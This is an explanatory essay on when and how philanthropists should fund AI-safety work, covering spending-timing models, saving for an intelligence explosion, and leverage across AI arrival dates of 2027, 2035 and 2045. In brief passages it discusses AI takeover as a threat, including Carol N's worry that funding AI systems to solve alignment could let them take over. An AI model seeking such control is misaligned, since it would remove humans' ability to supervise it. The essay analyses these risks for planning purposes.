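In the model, rushing research is inefficient because doubling a year's spending increases that year's progress by only 23%. Buying influence too early is also inefficient because influence has a half-life of about 2.8 years, as the companies a funder knows well may fall behind others.

Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, S. If AGI arrives at time t, the chance that it goes well is

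Q(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))).

At S₀ the chance is even, and l sets how sharply it rises around that point. Extra preparation achieves little when the field is far from ready, a great deal near S₀, and little again once success is nearly certain. The funder then chooses the spending that maximises

U = ∫ p(t) Q(t) e^(−δt) dt,

where p(t) describes when AGI is likely to arrive, and δ, set at 2% a year, allows mainly for other catastrophes that would make the work irrelevant.

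The table gives the approximate share of the fund that it would be best to spend each year, on average, from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

Funders were then spending at most 3% a year, so Cook and Corlouer concluded that they should probably spend faster. The best spending rate is higher if AGI is likely to come early, however hard the problem is. A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is likely to come early, but slower spending if it is likely to come late. A funder can then save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve.

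Better timing helps less than having more money. The best spending schedule raises U by 2% to 39% compared with steadily spending 4% a year, depending on the date and the difficulty. In the standard case, starting with ten times as much money more than doubles U, from 0.32 to 0.67.

They also consider a "fire alarm", a clear warning that AGI is about to arrive. If funders could spend a tenth of their money in the six months after such a warning, U would be 36% higher. But Trammell found a flaw in this part of the model. Cook accepted the criticism and said he had not recalculated the results.

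The model's 40 or so inputs are rough too. Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each, and sometimes only five. The $4 billion was based on an estimate of effective altruist wealth that included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose companies collapsed within weeks. The model also leaves out research that other people would fund anyway. A reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* noticed that in all the results, spending peaked after the single most likely date for AGI, and wondered whether that alone discredited the model.

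The finding that early arrival dates favour faster spending seems more reliable than any exact percentage. It is unclear whether funders still spend too slowly. Coefficient Giving alone expects to spend over $1 billion on AI in 2026, a quarter of what Cook and Corlouer thought the whole field had, but the wealth of the field's donors has also grown.

### Saving for the intelligence explosion

In 2026, MacAskill gave a new argument for saving that relies on AI arriving soon. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss whether donors should hold most of their money until the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems improve AI. They reject the idea that AGI is a deadline for spending. They think a donor who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly earn 10 to 100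 times their money by investing, because markets do not seem to expect transformative AI.

The money might also achieve more during the explosion. Charities struggle to grow because good staff are hard to find, and AI workers could remove that limit. A donor could fund thousands of them to work on pandemic defences or neglected philosophical questions. For a while, donors who adapted faster than large institutions could also find exceptionally cost-effective opportunities.

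In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, written for the funding platform Manifund, Carol N (2026) reports that MacAskill's draft suggested large donors might give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N recommends 30% to 50%, mainly because the other donors who expect transformative AI already own shares in AI companies, so their wealth will multiply too.

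In Carol N's example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all philanthropic money. If the donor waits, the $1 billion grows to $10 billion. But the wealth of new donors now waiting to give $100 billion a year also grows tenfold, so they can give $1 trillion a year. The donor's share of the total falls from 50% to about 1%. If a donor's impact is proportional to that share, waiting does more good only if each percentage point of the total does at least 50 times as much good later.

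MacAskill could answer that AI labour will let donors spend far more money well, so new donors will crowd the field less than they would today. But if AI workers were good enough to do everything a charity needs, humans might already have lost much of their control. Carol N suspects that giving AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment would amount to letting them take over. On this view, it would be safer to spend while people still have power and can supervise the systems they use.

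Waiting would also deprive organisations and donors of practice. New organisations take years to find out what works and to earn trust, and donors learn by making grants and checking the results. MacAskill partly agrees, and thinks some of the best gifts now may be those that enable donors to give more, and more effectively, during the explosion. He also worries that his argument could fail if learning to give well requires real-world experience that AI thinking can't speed up. A reader, Denkenberger, gave physical examples, such as building pilot factories and testing crops under simulated nuclear winter conditions.

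Another risk is that a donor who becomes a hundred times richer may no longer want to give the money away. MacAskill and Davidson suggest that donors could guard against this by irrevocably giving their funds to an independent foundation bound by a constitution. The donor would still get the investment returns but would lose the freedom to respond to surprises.

Zvi finds the plan baffling. He argues that by the time the money has multiplied, people will be dead, will have lost control, or will be succeeding with plenty of other funding. Carol N thinks Zvi and MacAskill disagree mainly about what is at stake. MacAskill sees so much still to gain or lose if humanity survives that he cares a great deal about opportunities after the main extinction risk has passed. Someone chiefly worried about an AI takeover has much less reason to save for that time.

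The disagreement matters less for the donor with $10,000. MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. A small donor will not run short of good projects to fund this year, though a billionaire might.

### What good an effort does at three arrival dates

People who spend now still have to decide which arrival date to prepare for. Mia Taylor and MacAskill examined this choice in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, January 2026). Leverage is how much good a given effort does if transformative AI arrives at a given time. Donors must also consider how likely AI is to arrive then, which leverage doesn't include.

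They distinguish two ways to improve the long-run future. Let p be the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, and V the expected value of the future if there is none. Then

takeover impact = Δp × V,

trajectory impact = p × ΔV.

Research on controlling AI systems mainly raises p, while preventing a small group from using AI to seize power mainly raises V. Raising either one is worth more when the other is high, because preventing an AI takeover matters more if the future will otherwise be good, and improving the future matters more if a takeover is unlikely.

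Taylor and MacAskill compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely leader | One of today's top American companies | Probably the United States, perhaps China | The United States or China, about equally |
| Progress after automation | Very fast, mostly through better software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
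| The world at that point | Much like today, with few rules on AI | Used to a decade of capable AI | AI is part of ordinary economic life |

The estimate of V for each date is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that there is no AI takeover and that the previous conditions hold. Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control almost everything. "Good-enough values" would lead people to a near-best future if they reflected well. The fourth condition is that people reflect well and can strike bargains with those who want something different.

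| Probability | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good-enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Reflection and bargaining succeed | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
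| **Value as published** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |
| Product of the four rows | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Taylor's published figure for 2045 is 0.14, but the inputs multiply to about 0.157. With the recalculated figure, the order of the three dates stays the same, but the advantage of 2035 over 2045 shrinks from 93% to about 75%. The small discrepancy in MacAskill's figure for 2045 could be due to rounding.

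Both rate 2035, the middle date, highest, partly because they expect power to be less concentrated then. If AI research is automated in 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and puts the risk of a coup in that case at 22%. By 2045 that coup risk falls to 7%, but China has a 50% chance of gaining the decisive advantage, and Taylor thinks extreme concentration of power is about as likely as not if it does. The total risk of extreme concentration from the two routes is roughly 24% in 2027, 21% in 2035 and 27% in 2045.

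However, for both Taylor and MacAskill, the rows on values and reflection account for about 85% of the gain from 2027 to 2035, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both have little to base these estimates on. Taylor calls the numbers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels particularly unsure about reflection.

### Different advice for different people

Preventing a takeover is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one on Taylor's published figures, and 54% more on MacAskill's. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore prepare for 2027 only if they could reduce it there by at least 1.3 points (Taylor) or 1.5 points (MacAskill).

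Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet that condition. If AI research is automated very soon, the field will be short of skilled people, and nobody will have time to train new ones.

Funders would find it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, but easier in ten. Effective altruism has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and at those rates its resources would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. Slower AI progress might also give funders more time to use controlled AI systems as researchers. Taylor and MacAskill therefore suggest that funders who want to prevent a takeover focus on arrival dates closer to 2035.

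They tentatively advise people who work on the quality of the future to focus on later arrival dates for AI, such as 2045. Takeover is probably less likely if AI arrives later, because governments will have had more warning and researchers more time, so improvements to V are more likely to count. It is unclear whether people could achieve larger improvements by then. They would understand the problems better, but they might have lost the close contact they now have with leading AI companies. If the leading project were in China, they might have almost no influence over it.

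The date transformative AI arrives affects which projects make sense as well as who should work on them. Recruiting school students, or supporting politicians who might reach high office in ten years, does little good if AI research is automated in 2027. Building a strong AI safety field in China takes a long time and matters most if China leads in AI. Detailed plans for using today's safety methods are most valuable if transformative AI arrives soon.

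Taylor and MacAskill put little trust in their numbers. They had expected later arrival to look best, because the early scenarios seemed chaotic, and changed their minds largely because of China. They say 2027 could easily have come out best if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day. Their main point is that anyone comparing dates should consider how good the future would be, as well as how much they can reduce the risk.

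### The case for preparing for an early arrival

Multiplier summarises several reasons Greenblatt gives for thinking that work aimed at an early arrival does more good. World leaders and many others will probably pay more attention to AI if the transition takes longer, so early scenarios are more neglected. Early scenarios are also easier to plan for, because people already know which companies, techniques and politicians are likely to matter. Those who hold this view also expect an early transition to be more dangerous, which leaves more risk to remove.

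Whether greater danger increases leverage depends on the kind of work. Suppose, as an invented example, that takeover risk is 40% if AI research is automated in 2027 and 20% if that happens in 2035, and that a safety programme removes a twentieth of the risk in either case. The programme would reduce the risk by two percentage points in 2027 and one in 2035. Even after allowing for the better future that Taylor and MacAskill expect in the later scenario, it would do about 30% to 50% more good in the earlier one. But a project that improves the future by a fixed amount, and only if there is no takeover, would do a third more good in the later scenario, because the chance of avoiding takeover is 80% rather than 60%.

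The example assumes that the programme works equally well in both cases. By December 2026, only about a year remained before the end of the 2027 scenario, so that assumption holds only for work that gets results very quickly.

Supporters of preparing for early arrival add that this work would still be useful if AI came later, and that work designed for the 2040s might come too late to help with an early transition. Forethought partly agrees, since research groups that form now could move on to other problems later. But it points out that some preparations for a late arrival need to start early, so people cannot postpone them until they know when AI will arrive.

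Multiplier expresses the case for early arrival as a set of weights. It starts with a rough division, which Greenblatt endorsed, of the most important decisions about AI by when people will make them. It then triples the weight on decisions before 2029 and cuts the weight on those after 2036 to a third.

| When people make the decisions | Share of importance | Leverage weight | Share after weighting |
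|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The leverage weights can reverse a career decision. A person could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy that would make them 40% more effective in each year from 2029 to 2036. Without the weights, working throughout scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points and taking the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. With the weights, working throughout scores 87 and taking the degree scores 61.

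The answer is sensitive to the first weight. If the weights for the other two periods stay the same, the degree is the better choice only if work before 2029 has less than 1.2 times the leverage of later work. The proposal's author concedes that the weights may be totally wrong, because they came from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey at Coefficient Giving. The arguments for the weights also concern reducing risk, so they are less useful to people trying to improve futures in which no takeover happens.

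### Projects that take five years

Ord thinks people who work on AI risk may already be focusing too much on transformative AI arriving early. Many valuable projects take years to produce results, such as founding a research field or building a movement. In 2009 he and MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to effective charities. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members, and Ord estimates that they have done thousands of times as much good as his own donations would have.

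One reader disagreed about the present balance, saying that many people research problems other than alignment without asking how anyone would solve them if AI arrived soon. This objection is fair against research that produces only a plan for later, but weaker against a project that could achieve its aim before AI arrives.

Ord gives the example of writing a book. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice* because he feared AGI might arrive too soon, and afterwards he thought there was no time for another book. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, including time for planning, finding a publisher, writing, publication and readers' responses. If transformative AI has a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within those five years, and would make the book worthless, the book still has 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have had.

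If a quick project does equal good whenever AI arrives, a book must therefore be at least 1.25 times as good to be the better choice. If quick work does three times as much good when AI arrives early, as Multiplier suggests, its expected value is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, and the book must be at least 1.75 times as good. If the chance of arrival within five years is 40%, the book must be at least three times as good.

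These thresholds rule out many slow projects, but Ord points out that people's best options are often several times as good as their second best. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it is still their best about half the time after they account for AI.
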